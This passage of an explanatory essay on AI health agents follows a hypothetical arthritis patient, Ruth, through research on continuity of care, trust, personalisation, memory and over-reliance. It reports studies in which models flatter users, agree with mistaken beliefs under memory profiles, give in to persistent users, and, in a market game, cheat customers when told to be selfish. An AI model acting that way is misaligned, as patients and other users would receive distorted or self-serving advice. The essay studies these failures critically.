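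Doctors also have a duty to refer patients when a problem lies outside their competence. Ruth may not know where rheumatology ends and liver medicine begins, but her rheumatologist does. If he didn't refer her, her general confidence in him could easily extend to subjects he knows little about.

Finally, liability means that a negligent doctor may have to pay for the harm. The laboratory results suggest that this is the most important safeguard, but it works much better in a laboratory, where the rules prevent the seller from undertreating anyone. A real patient has to show that the doctor was negligent and that the negligence caused the harm, which is often impossible. If Ruth's arthritis were slightly worse over a winter, she would have little evidence for a claim. The other safeguards therefore matter too, and even all of them together do not guarantee good care.

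### Does it help to keep the same doctor?

Those protections apply from the first appointment. A relationship that lasts for years may bring further benefits, and most research on this concerns general practitioners (GPs). *Personal GP continuity improves healthcare outcomes in primary care populations*, a systematic review from 2025, covers four studies of mortality with 5.6 million patients in total. In one of them, patients who had kept the same GP for two or three years had 8% lower odds of dying than those who had kept theirs for one year, and after more than 15 years the odds were 25% lower. The reviewers conclude that continuity probably reduces premature deaths by 10 to 15%, and rate the certainty of the evidence as moderate.

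Patients in these studies were not randomly assigned to keep or lose their doctor. People who stay with one GP for 15 years have usually not moved far, and they may be wealthier or have steadier lives. Serious illness can also interrupt care from a single GP, because dying patients see specialists and emergency doctors. Researchers adjust for such differences, but only those they have recorded.

A Norwegian study, *Continuity and breaches in GP care and their associations with mortality*, reduces the second problem by measuring continuity in 2013–2016 and deaths in 2017–2018. Among people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a serious lung condition, those with the least continuity had a 47% higher risk of dying than those with the most. But someone whose lungs were already failing in 2016 might have seen many doctors that year because of the illness and died of it the next.

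The result can also depend on what researchers count. Geroldinger, Sauter and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality and continuity of care*, studied 51,717 people in Lower Austria who took diabetes drugs. High continuity was associated with higher mortality when they counted visits to doctors of every kind, but not when they counted only visits to GPs. *Effects of continuity of care on health outcomes among patients with diabetes*, a review that also covers high blood pressure, found strong associations between continuity and both lower mortality and fewer complications, but hardly any with various health indicators. That is a little odd if better routine treatment explains the lower mortality and fewer complications.

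In *Primary Health Care Services and Continuity of Care*, an April 2026 study of 84,063 older people, those who saw a GP they knew had a 20% lower risk of an unplanned hospital stay than those who saw a new one. The risk was only 7% lower for people who saw their usual GP. This is another puzzling result, because if familiarity were the cause, one would expect seeing the usual doctor to lower the risk at least as much.

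Continuity still seems likely to help somewhat, but it is hard to tell why. A doctor who knows Ruth might notice that she looks thinner, feel more responsible for her, or hear things she would not tell a stranger. Ruth could also confide in an agent, and it might detect the weight loss if she mentions her weight. The studies therefore give some reason to hope that a long history with an agent could be useful, but not to expect the same reduction in deaths. No comparable studies of agents exist yet.

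### Where the agent differs from the rheumatologist

The agent knows some things about Ruth that her rheumatologist doesn't, because he sees her three times a year and by December she writes to it on most nights. But he can press on a swollen joint, and he knows which questions to ask. Du and colleagues watched a patient ask GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, about constant neck pain while a doctor looked on. The doctor thought GPT-4 asked too few questions and suggested adding that the pain had lasted for years and got worse with heat. The patient found GPT-4's mention of ibuprofen plausible, but the doctor objected to it. The doctor may not have been right, but the patient had no basis for raising the issue.

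Evidence from one patient and an old model is limited. Du and colleagues also cite a trial of AMIE, a system built for diagnostic conversations, which performed strongly in text chats with trained patient actors across 159 scenarios. So a language model can ask good follow-up questions, but the trial doesn't show whether Ruth's agent does so when she mentions nausea in passing.

The agent is clearly more available than the rheumatologist. It answers at three in the morning, when the alternative is usually no advice. But the rheumatologist's absence has one benefit, because it means Ruth has to talk to other people between appointments.

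The agent and a human doctor are more evenly matched on memory. A busy doctor forgets patients and depends on notes, which can be wrong. But he has a duty to keep accurate records, and the nurse, the GP and the pharmacist all read parts of them and may notice a mistake. Only Ruth is likely to notice that the agent has recorded her as refusing injections, and she would have to look for the entry.

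Competence is difficult to compare because a model's test score doesn't show how much it helps a user. In a study that Du and colleagues describe, 1,298 members of the public worked through ten invented medical scenarios. Those who used language models were no better than the control group at deciding what care to seek, and worse at identifying the condition, although the models did well on their own. Ruth might do better because she has a year of practice and her records are connected, but she would also be slower to doubt an answer.

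Loyalty is even harder to judge from outside. Erlei and Meub had GPT-5.1, another OpenAI model, play both the customers and the experts in the credence goods market. Experts with no stated objective, or with an instruction to be selfish, tended to cheat whenever the rules allowed it. When they were instructed to care about equality or total welfare, cheating nearly disappeared in single-round markets. Over 16 rounds, experts without such instructions kept cheating, and reputation made little difference. The result suggests that a model's loyalty depends heavily on its instructions, many of which are written by the agent's provider. It does not show that Ruth's agent would cheat her, because the game's instructions specified profits and a health agent isn't paid for each treatment it recommends.

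It would help if Ruth could read the provider's instructions. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) let human experts hand their decisions to a language model and choose its objective. Many chose one that put total welfare ahead of their own profit. When customers could see the objective, these experts attracted far more business than selfish ones, and the market became much more efficient. These gains vanished when the objective was hidden. A real provider's instructions are longer and vaguer than an objective in a laboratory game, so publishing them might help less.

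The provider's incentives also differ from a doctor's. A surgeon who charges by the operation gains from unnecessary operations, whereas a provider that sells subscriptions gains when customers keep subscribing. This rewards good advice, but also anything else that keeps Ruth coming back.

If the rheumatologist gives Ruth harmful advice, he has to explain it and could lose his licence. An agent cannot be held accountable in this way, so someone else has to be. In *Not someone, but something*, an opinion paper on medical AI, Beger (2025) warns that responsibility can be divided among developers, institutions and users until nobody clearly has it. One proposed response is to place fiduciary duties on providers.

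Ruth can leave either adviser. If she changes clinics, her new doctor can usually get her records and is trained to interpret them. If she leaves the agent, she may have to rebuild much of its information about her elsewhere. The provider can also change or close the agent, whereas a doctor who stops treating her is supposed to give her time to find another. Limiting her relationship with the agent is harder than ending it. The rheumatologist's appointments end, and he would probably suggest a counsellor if she rang him every night. An agent is available at any hour, and it can move from methotrexate to her marriage in one conversation unless its designers have set a limit.

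### Can anyone trust an AI system, or only rely on it?

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it. A burglar may rely on a homeowner to leave the house at nine every Monday, but it would be strange to say that he trusts her to. A patient with a chronic illness does trust the GP who has supported him for 15 years. Hatherley draws on two accounts of the difference. On the first, held by Baier and several other philosophers, trusting someone involves believing that they are motivated by good will or by the truster's interests. On the second, it means holding that they ought to do what they are trusted to do, so they deserve blame if they don't try. Hatherley argues that AI systems cannot be trusted on either account, because they have no motives and cannot deserve blame.

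His conclusion assumes that trust requires good will or responsibility, and that AI systems have neither. The first assumption is partly a matter of definition, since people can trust an autopilot in Lee and See's sense. The second seemed safer in 2020, when Hatherley's examples included programs that detect eye disease in photographs. An agent that pursues goals, and treats people better when its instructions tell it to, has something that works a little like a motive. The philosopher Russell Hardin, whom Hatherley quotes, would not accept this as grounds for trust. He wrote that he would not trust an automaton even if its makers had programmed it to serve his interests, though he might rely on it heavily. The claim about blame seems stronger, since it is hard to see what blaming the agent would achieve.

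Hatherley deliberately leaves out trust in institutions, which may be the most important kind for Ruth. Baier's account allows for trust in companies, which can make promises, break them and deserve blame for it. So even if Hatherley is right about the agent, Ruth can trust its provider in a fuller sense than she can trust the agent, and the provider can betray her.

Beger argues that trust in AI is real but "technical and structural" rather than emotional. It is confidence that people designed and tested the system well, that they will disclose changes to it, and that someone will answer for its mistakes. Hatherley could reply that this is only reliance called trust, and he suggests the term "reliable AI" instead. Much of their disagreement is about the word "trust". Both accept that the machine does not care about the patient and that responsibility has to rest with people. Beger's argument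 depends on someone actually taking that responsibility. If nobody is accountable for a bad answer about a missed dose, Ruth lacks good grounds even for structural trust.

They differ more over what patients stand to lose. Hatherley thinks that trust between people has value in itself, and that patients give some of it up when they turn to an AI system instead of a doctor. This premise is stronger for some questions than for others. A patient who wants to know what a liver value means may lose nothing, but one who is frightened about her illness might lose a good deal, unless nobody else is available at the time.

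In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini and colleagues (2024) ask instead what would make a relationship with an AI assistant appropriate. They start from values found in good human relationships, including benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care, and use them to identify risks such as exploiting a user's emotional dependence. Their approach works even if the assistant has no motives, but standards for human relationships must still make sense when one side is a product. This is easiest to accept if the standards apply to the company that designs the assistant. Ruth's messages in December could then be a problem even if every answer about her joints was correct, for instance if the provider had designed the agent to keep her writing when she would have been better off waking her husband.

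## Does knowing the user improve the advice or make it more flattering?

Ruth's agent has information about her illness, such as her blood results and medication, and about what she likes, fears and believes. Both kinds can make its answers more useful, but the second also helps the model predict which answer she is hoping for. Researchers have measured the benefit and the harm, though mostly in separate studies and with general models rather than specialist agents.

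### What personal information adds

Personalisation means changing an answer because of who the user is. Advice that is right for most people can be wrong or even dangerous for someone with a particular history, and useless to someone who can't afford it or has different goals. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) therefore rescores ChatGPT's answers to real users against a running profile of each person's conditions, finances and family situation.

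Patients often don't know which facts matter. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google Research ran four studies with 163 people and found that participants valued an AI that asked for personal details first, even when this delayed the answer by several turns. An agent linked to the user's records could find some of those details without asking.

*Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026), a later Google study by Sayres, Chen and colleagues, tested how much the records help. It matched 2,257 health questions with the records of 1,945 real patients, with names and dates changed. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash answered with no record, with a summary of about 270 words (age, sex, conditions and drugs), and with the full clinical notes, which averaged nearly 13,000 words. Clinicians rated a subset of 95 for helpfulness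 on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.13 without a record, 0.53 with the summary and 0.49 with the full notes.

That is a large improvement. The clinicians saw no significant difference between answers that used the short summary and answers that used the full notes, though an automated rater preferred the full notes. The clinicians also found no significant gain in safety or accuracy, partly because the general answers already scored well on both. The test probably favours personalisation somewhat, because the researchers chose questions that suited each record and the raters could see the record when they judged the general answer.

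The records also caused new mistakes. The automated rater found errors about time, such as treating a discontinued drug as current, in 2.8% of answers based on the summary and 5.7% of those based on the full notes. Clinicians also noticed that the model could focus too narrowly on known conditions. When one patient asked how to treat skin redness, it considered only explanations that fitted conditions already in the record, and it did not clearly tell the patient to see a doctor. An agent that knows Ruth has arthritis could similarly attribute any new pain to arthritis without considering other causes.

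*Safe for Whom?* (2025) also casts doubt on whether context makes advice much safer. Judges rated the safety of health and financial advice, either with or without knowing the user's circumstances. Including those circumstances in the question made little difference to how safe the answers were. For some of the more vulnerable users, health advice still scored about a point lower on a seven-point scale when the judge knew their situation. Personal information therefore seems to make answers more helpful but not reliably safer.

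### One question with and without a record

One question in the Google study was "What is the clinical significance of tachycardia?" Tachycardia is a fast heart rate. The patient's record showed that her tachycardia was persistent, and that she had also lost weight and was chronically tired.

Without the record, the model explained what tachycardia is and what it can lead to, listed possible causes, including stress, other illnesses and heart problems, and suggested that the patient review her medical history. This is a reasonable answer for a student or a worried stranger, but it leaves the patient to work out for herself that her weight loss and tiredness might be connected with her heart rate, which she may not have known when she asked.

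When the model had the record, its answer described her tachycardia as persistent and as a possible clue to her other symptoms. Sayres and colleagues use the case as an example of how a general answer could be unhelpful to a particular patient. The personalised answer could still be wrong about the cause, but it gives her a better reason to see a doctor and something specific to ask about.

Suppose the agent had also saved a note from an earlier conversation: "User believes her fast heartbeat is due to stress." This note is also about her and closely matches the question. It could prompt the model to explain why stress is unlikely to have caused months of weight loss. It could also lead the model to open with stress, reassure her, and mention the other causes briefly at the end. The second answer would look just as personal as the first, and she would probably like it better.

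### Why the same information can produce flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. One common explanation is that companies train the model, which all users share, partly on human approval, by having many people choose between pairs of answers. If people tend to prefer agreement, the model learns to agree. A profile of the user then helps it predict what that user would approve of.

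A calculation with invented numbers shows how a profile could change the answer. When Ruth asks whether she can skip a dose, the model can tell her that it's fine or tell her to ring the clinic. Suppose that 80% of people who hope to skip a dose approve of "it's fine" and 40% approve of "ring the clinic". Among people who are worried about skipping, 30% approve of "it's fine" and 90% approve of "ring the clinic". If the model knows nothing about the user and both types are equally common, the expected approval is

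it's fine: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%

ring the clinic: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65%

so a model that aims for approval sends her to the clinic. But suppose its notes make it 90% likely that she hopes to skip. Then

it's fine: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%

ring the clinic: 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 90% = 45%

and the better answer loses. Nothing about methotrexate has changed. Real models don't do this sum explicitly, but training on approval could produce behaviour that resembles it. The same process is harmless, and even useful, when the choice really is a matter of taste, such as whether she would like a reminder in the morning or the evening.

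The explanation depends on people preferring agreement even when it is undeserved, and the evidence for that is mixed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta examined three large collections of human comparisons. In one, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. In another, the figures were nearly equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. When users made mistaken moral claims, people strongly preferred agreement in one collection and slightly preferred disagreement in another.

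Some of the pressure may come instead from automated judges, models that grade another model's answers during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, and these instructions sometimes rewarded answers for validating the user's views. They then trained a small model with instructions that either promoted or suppressed each of 20 values. The rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the instructions promoted the value than when they suppressed it. The researchers chose values that seemed likely to have this effect, so the result shows that the mechanism can work but not how common it is.

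### How profiles change agreement

Jain, Park and colleagues used real people's conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026). They recruited 38 American students, who sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages each over two weeks. The researchers then took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that all ten posters had. Five models responded to shortened versions, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?". An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong.

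Without any context, 30% of answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault, compared with 36% from Claude Sonnet 4 and 73% from GPT 4.1 Mini. When the models received a memory profile, which was a summary of one student's conversations, the rate rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini, to about 75%, by 33 points for Claude and by 16 points for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1's rate did not change significantly. Llama 4 Scout's rate did not change significantly with a profile, but it rose by 25 points when the model received the full conversations.

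Some of the scenarios are less clear-cut than the forum's verdicts suggest. In one, a person who works full-time asks if it is wrong to want some quiet after work, and many sensible people would say no. This ambiguity makes the starting rates hard to interpret, but it does not explain why they rose with a profile, because the questions were the same with and without one.

A more serious problem is that the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, while the full conversations did not. For Gemini, Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini, the full conversations raised agreement by only 12, 2 and 4 points. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction may matter more than the information. How well the model understood the student's personality also made no significant difference, and for some models even unrelated conversations increased agreement. These results don't fit well with the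 idea that the model works out what each user wants to hear. A second test in the same study fits that idea better, because the models' explanations of political topics moved towards the student's views only if the model had inferred those views correctly.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues had better controls, but their users were fictional. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular user, and recorded in advance whether that user's claim deserved agreement. Across the 14 models they tested, placing a one-paragraph profile of that user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose in every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user changed little, so the profile's content mattered, not just its presence.

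Rates of inappropriate agreement varied much more between models than they did when a model was given a user profile. Before any personalisation, they ranged from 0.2% to 48%. The user's manner also had a larger effect than the profile. The average rate was 34% when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it. The profile had almost the same effect on high-stakes questions as on medium-stakes ones.

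Neither study shows what happens after a year. Jain and colleagues expect models to mirror their users more after longer contact, but they did not test this. In the Meta study, the effect of the profile shrank to between 2 and 4 points when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. Ruth has a very long history with her agent, but it starts each new conversation from a short profile, which is closer to the condition where the effect was largest.

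### How memory can keep a mistake and lose the correction

Suppose Ruth once told the agent that she could make up for a missed week of methotrexate by doubling the next dose, and the agent explained that this was dangerous. The software may later save her belief but leave out the agent's correction. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues tested for this kind of failure with a benchmark called MIST. For science, medical and moral questions with accepted answers, they had language models write conversations in which a user expressed a misconception about each question. The tested model then answered the question with access to either the whole conversation or only the notes that a commercial memory product had extracted from it.

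Researchers counted how often a model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly on its own. On moral questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when given the whole conversation and 41.2% of the time when given notes from a product called Mem0. With notes from two other products, MemOS and Zep, the rates were 34.3% and 18.1%. On science and medical questions the increase was much smaller, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. The model may have learned the scientific facts too well for a note to change its answer, whereas it may treat a note about someone's moral views as a preference to respect.

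Mem0 apparently saved what the user said and little of what the assistant said. The model adopted the wrong moral answer in 44% of cases when the assistant had supported the user's mistake, and in 42% when it had criticised it. If the user had accepted the criticism, the rate fell to 7%. Ruth's own reply would therefore matter a good deal. If she answered "oh, I didn't know that", the note would probably be right, but if she changed the subject, the note could include her mistake and omit the warning. Notes can also help. When the user had been right, Mem0's notes corrected most of the moral answers that the model had got wrong unaided, and more than a third of the scientific ones.

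*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that memory had a larger effect on factual questions. When a question was preceded by a familiar but false memory, such as the user's school having taught that the Great Wall is visible from space, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%. Its accuracy without the memory was already well below that of GPT-5.2 on the MIST science questions, where GPT-5.2 got about 88% right unaided. The larger effect may be because a false memory does the most damage when the model is unsure. That would be bad for Ruth, since the questions she most needs help with are often the uncertain ones.

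These errors can occur without flattery. A model might adopt the user's belief because it treats the note as evidence, much as a new doctor might trust a mistaken entry in a patient's file. The result is the same for the patient, but the remedy depends on the cause. Training a model to flatter users less might not help if the memory software has discarded the correction, and Bensal and colleagues reduced the problem by changing only what the software saved.

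### Does it help if the model acts as an adviser?

One study suggests that personalisation is safer when a model's role is to give advice, as a specialist agent's is. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence in LLMs* (2026), Kelley and Riedl tested nine models with short descriptions of invented people, written by a model from randomly chosen traits such as age, income and agreeableness. Each tested model answered every question with and without a description, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which of the two answers showed more of a given quality. If the description made no difference, the judge should have picked the personalised answer half the time.

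| Quality compared | Open questions asking for advice | Questions about whether the user behaved badly |
|---|---|---|
| More emotionally validating | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| More hedged, less directive | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| More accepting of the user's view of the problem | 26.8% | 50.9% |
| Places more responsibility on the user | Not measured | 50.3% |

Personalised answers were warmer and more tentative on both open questions and questions about behaviour. But on open questions they were much more likely to challenge how the user saw the problem, and on questions about behaviour they blamed the user as much as unpersonalised answers did. In a debate, however, personalisation made the models more open to the other person's opinion in about 70% of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl suggest that models follow patterns from their training text, in which advisers use what they know about a client to diagnose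 the problem, while peers look for common ground.

A description of the user made less difference on factual questions. When a user insisted on a wrong answer to a law or philosophy question, the models' accuracy fell by 14 or 15 points without a description of that user and by 15 or 16 points with one. This is compatible with the damage that false memories did in the other studies, because those memories contained the mistake itself, whereas a random description contains nothing about the question.

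The finding about advice is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a model would tell a user she was wrong about a drug. One of the open questions was how to prevent buyer's remorse after a large purchase, which involves no false belief for an adviser to correct. A model with information about the user's anxiety might reply that her anxiety is the real issue. The judge would count this as challenging her view, whether it was perceptive or an unhelpful guess about her character.

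The adviser's role also cannot explain why Kelley and Riedl's results conflict with those of Jain and colleagues. Both studies used posts from the same Reddit forum and asked models whether the poster had behaved badly, yet Jain and colleagues found much more agreement, while Kelley and Riedl found no change in blame. Differences in method seem a better explanation. Jain and colleagues used summaries of real conversations and told the model to personalise, whereas Kelley and Riedl used random traits and gave no such instruction. Random traits seldom bear on the quarrel, and the Meta study also found that a profile of the wrong person had little effect.

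The scoring differed too. Jain and colleagues limited answers to 75 words and checked whether they contained any criticism. Kelley and Riedl allowed about 250 words, which leaves more room for mild criticism, and compared the amount of blame in two answers. The two studies also had no models in common. It isn't possible to say how much each difference contributed, but the instruction to personalise is the one providers could most easily change. Ruth's agent is probably closer to the conditions in Jain and colleagues' study, because its profile comes from her conversations and the product exists to tailor answers to her.

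Kelley and Riedl also ran a test that is more relevant to a specialist agent. They instructed the model to help a simulated user reach a long-term goal, such as sticking to a budget, that conflicted with an immediate wish, such as finding reasons to buy something. The user pushed back for ten rounds, and the model gave in more as the rounds went on. Knowing the user's traits did not make this worse, but the model gave in significantly more often when the user argued from personal experience.

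Kelley and Riedl group this test with debates, as a case of the model acting as a peer. That seems odd, because much of an adviser's job is helping a client towards a goal she finds difficult. If the test counts as advice, the adviser's role gives little protection against a persistent user with a moving story. The result comes from one model with simulated users, and the prompt spelled out why pleasing the user would be tempting, so the size of the effect may be different in real use. But the situation is realistic, because Ruth has good personal reasons for wanting to skip her dose and can keep explaining them until the wedding if she doesn't like the agent's first answer.

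### Memories that don't belong in the answer

Personal information can also make an answer worse without making it more flattering. If a user once mentioned a difficult time at school, an agent may bring it up when she asks about her blood pressure. In *PersistBench* (2026), Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues gave 18 models short lists of memories, ten on average, followed by a question. Half of the cases designed to provoke failure included memories from another part of the user's life that were irrelevant to the question. The other half included beliefs or personal attributes that should not have affected the answer. The median failure rate was 53% for the first group and 97% for the second.

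These failure rates are much higher than a user asking ordinary questions would see. To find weaknesses, the researchers used a search procedure that kept changing the memories and questions until several models failed, then kept the cases that models outside the search also failed. The comparison between models is more informative. GPT-5.2 misused memories least, but Claude Opus 4.5 did best on a separate set of questions where memories were needed, so avoiding bad uses of memory and making good use of it seem to be partly different skills.

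*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with and without memory on 1,700 test items covering irrelevant personal references, sycophancy, and repetitive answers to different questions. Every memory system lowered the scores, by 26% to 61%. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a model without memory cannot bring up a memory at the wrong moment, so it gets nearly full marks for relevance. But the models with memory also scored worse on sycophancy. With GPT-4o-mini, for example, the score for resisting false factual claims fell from 81 to between 38 and 44, depending on the memory system.

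They traced much of the problem to two causes. The memory software nearly always returned something, even when it had stored nothing related to the question. The model then gave the retrieved text more than twice as much weight as the question, after allowing for length. Better recall did not solve this. With GPT-4o-mini, the system that was best at recalling facts about the user scored 42 out of 100 for using them appropriately, while a simple search of old conversations recalled much less but scored 56.

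A specialist agent has less reason to store facts about the user's schooldays, which may help it avoid the problem if it is kept separate from the user's other conversations. Health in ChatGPT, however, can draw on ordinary conversations as well as medical ones. A narrow subject also makes irrelevant facts harder to recognise. Hu and colleagues included questions that resembled something in the user's history but were not about it, and the memory software often rated the stored facts as highly similar. Almost everything in Ruth's file resembles a question about health. If she asks about a sore shoulder after a day in the garden, her arthritis will look relevant, and the agent has to judge whether it is.

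## Do people rely on these advisers more than the advice deserves?

To tell whether people rely too much on an adviser, researchers ask them many questions with known answers and count how often they accept or reject advice that contradicts their own answers. A single decision, such as Ruth's in September, isn't enough to tell.

### How researchers measure reliance

In a typical experiment, people answer a question, hear from an adviser, and then answer again. If the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far each person moved toward the advice. Someone who guesses 40, hears 80 and settles on 70 has moved three-quarters of the way, so the advice has a weight of 0.75. If there are only two possible answers, researchers count how often people switch and record whether switching made them right or wrong.

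Suppose Ruth and the agent separately answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about her treatment. She gets 60 right and the agent gets 80. Their errors are independent, so the agent is no more likely to fail on the questions she finds hard.

| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth right | 48 | 12 |
| Ruth wrong | 32 | 8 |

She scores 60 if she never follows the agent and 80 if she always does. If she could follow it only when it was right, she would keep her 60 correct answers and gain another 32, for a total of 92.

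They disagree on 44 questions. Let a be the share of the agent's 32 good corrections that she accepts, and b the share of its 12 bad ones. Then

score = 60 + 32a − 12b

Over-reliance shows up as a high b and under-reliance as a low a. If she accepts three-quarters of the good corrections and three-quarters of the bad ones, she scores 75, which is worse than following blindly. Even if she rejected every bad correction, she would need to accept more than 20 of the 32 good ones to beat blind following. When an adviser is better than its user, rejecting some of its corrections helps only if the user rejects more bad ones than good ones. So a figure for how often people follow AI advice can't show over-reliance unless it separates good advice from bad.

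Sycophancy makes the agent's advice less useful. Suppose the agent repeats Ruth's own answer in half of the 44 cases where they would have differed. It then withholds 16 good corrections and 6 bad ones, so always following it gives 80 − 16 + 6 = 70, and the best she could possibly do falls from 92 to 76. But she and the agent now agree on 78 questions instead of 56, so it may well seem more reliable to her.

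Real questions are messier than this. A wrong answer about a dose matters more than an unnecessary phone call, but each counts as one error. Ruth also tends to ask the agent before forming her own view, so there is no first answer to compare.

### Can people tell good medical advice from bad?

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in NEJM AI in 2025), 300 people without medical training judged answers to patients' questions. Some answers came from doctors on an online health platform, and the rest came from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Physicians had sorted the GPT-3 answers by accuracy. Participants could not tell which answers doctors had written. They rated even the low-accuracy AI answers slightly above the doctors' answers on every measure, including validity and trustworthiness, although the difference was not significant. They rated the high-accuracy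 AI answers significantly above the doctors' on most measures, so accuracy may have made some difference to them, but not enough for them to rate the low-accuracy answers below the doctors'.

Rating a stranger's answer is easier than deciding what to do about one's own symptoms. Doctors who reply to strangers online may also write briefly, and readers could mistake a longer answer for a better one.

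In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 British adults to read about a person with symptoms, name the conditions that might explain them, and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants who used a language model did no better than the control group. When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models chose the correct course of action in 56.3% of cases, and people who used them did so in fewer than 44.2%.

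In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of conversations, so users must often have seen the right suggestion and left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

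In one pair of conversations, two users described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither user could have known from their own conversation how easily the answer could change.

The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all now out of date, and the participants were not really ill. Ruth's connected records might supply details she forgets to mention, but they would not help her recognise which of the agent's suggestions are right, the task the participants did worst at.

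### Experience helps when someone supplies the right answer

Unlike the participants in those studies, Ruth has months of experience with her agent. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experience teaches people how far to rely on an assistant. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a chatbot and answered again. The researchers had told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

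When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they quickly learned whether to trust an assistant. One that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they didn't learn to distrust the assistant that was always wrong. It persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive.

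Reliance was also high from the start, rather than building up gradually, and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In the last of the four experiments, with feedback, participants relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65%, though the human advisers were other participants, not professionals. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

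These were five short conversations about puzzles, so they are a poor model of a year with a health agent. The questions were also unusually hard. In a pilot, students got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing, so their own judgement was little help in checking the chatbot. On the other hand, an agent's mistakes should be harder to notice when they are occasional than when it is always wrong.

Feedback may therefore matter more to Ruth than the length of the relationship. She has had some feedback about blood results but none about missed doses.

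### Law, money and personal problems

People show a similar preference for AI in legal advice. Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, ran three experiments with 288 lay people. When participants did not know who had written a piece of legal advice, they were more willing to act on ChatGPT's than on a lawyer's. Yet in the third experiment, participants could tell the two apart more often than chance. The experiments did not measure whether the advice was accurate, so participants may have been right to prefer ChatGPT's.

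Courts provide feedback, but a litigant can ignore it. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the insurer Nippon Life alleges that a woman named Dela Torre used ChatGPT to help her file 21 motions, among other papers. When the court denied a motion of hers, she allegedly used ChatGPT again to bring a new lawsuit. OpenAI responded that the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever", according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*.

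People can trust a chatbot's advice about money more than a person's without acting on it any differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic. The chatbots shared more facts and gave more reasons, but donations did not differ between the three groups. People may have firmer views about charity than about pensions, so advice on investments could have a larger effect.

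Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of whether people act on personal advice from AI, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They recruited 2,302 people in Britain, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of that group reported following its advice. The rate was lower for very severe problems, but still 62%, and people were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as trivial advice.

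Of the participants who sought advice, 75.6% reported following it, but so did 59.5% of the control group, who had talked about their hobbies with a chatbot that was not instructed to advise them. Some of the control group may really have tried a new recipe or running route, and others may have said yes to be polite. The difference of 16 percentage points is therefore a better guide to the effect of seeking advice than the 75.6%. Reported following rose slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%, when the model had personal information about the participant, although it gave no more advice.

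It isn't clear that these people over-relied on the model. The researchers used an automated filter to catch harmful messages before anyone read them, and estimate that without it only 22 participants would have seen one. The filter could have missed others, since the researchers checked by hand only the messages it flagged, but the advice seems to have been mostly safe. In the long run, the advice group's well-being was no better than that of people who had chatted about hobbies, so the advice also seems to have done little good, though a general measure of well-being might miss a narrow benefit, such as a less painful back.

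*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants seldom adopted moral advice from an AI that justified it badly. This caution gives people some protection against an adviser that argues poorly, but less against a language model, which can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer.

### How good is the advice?

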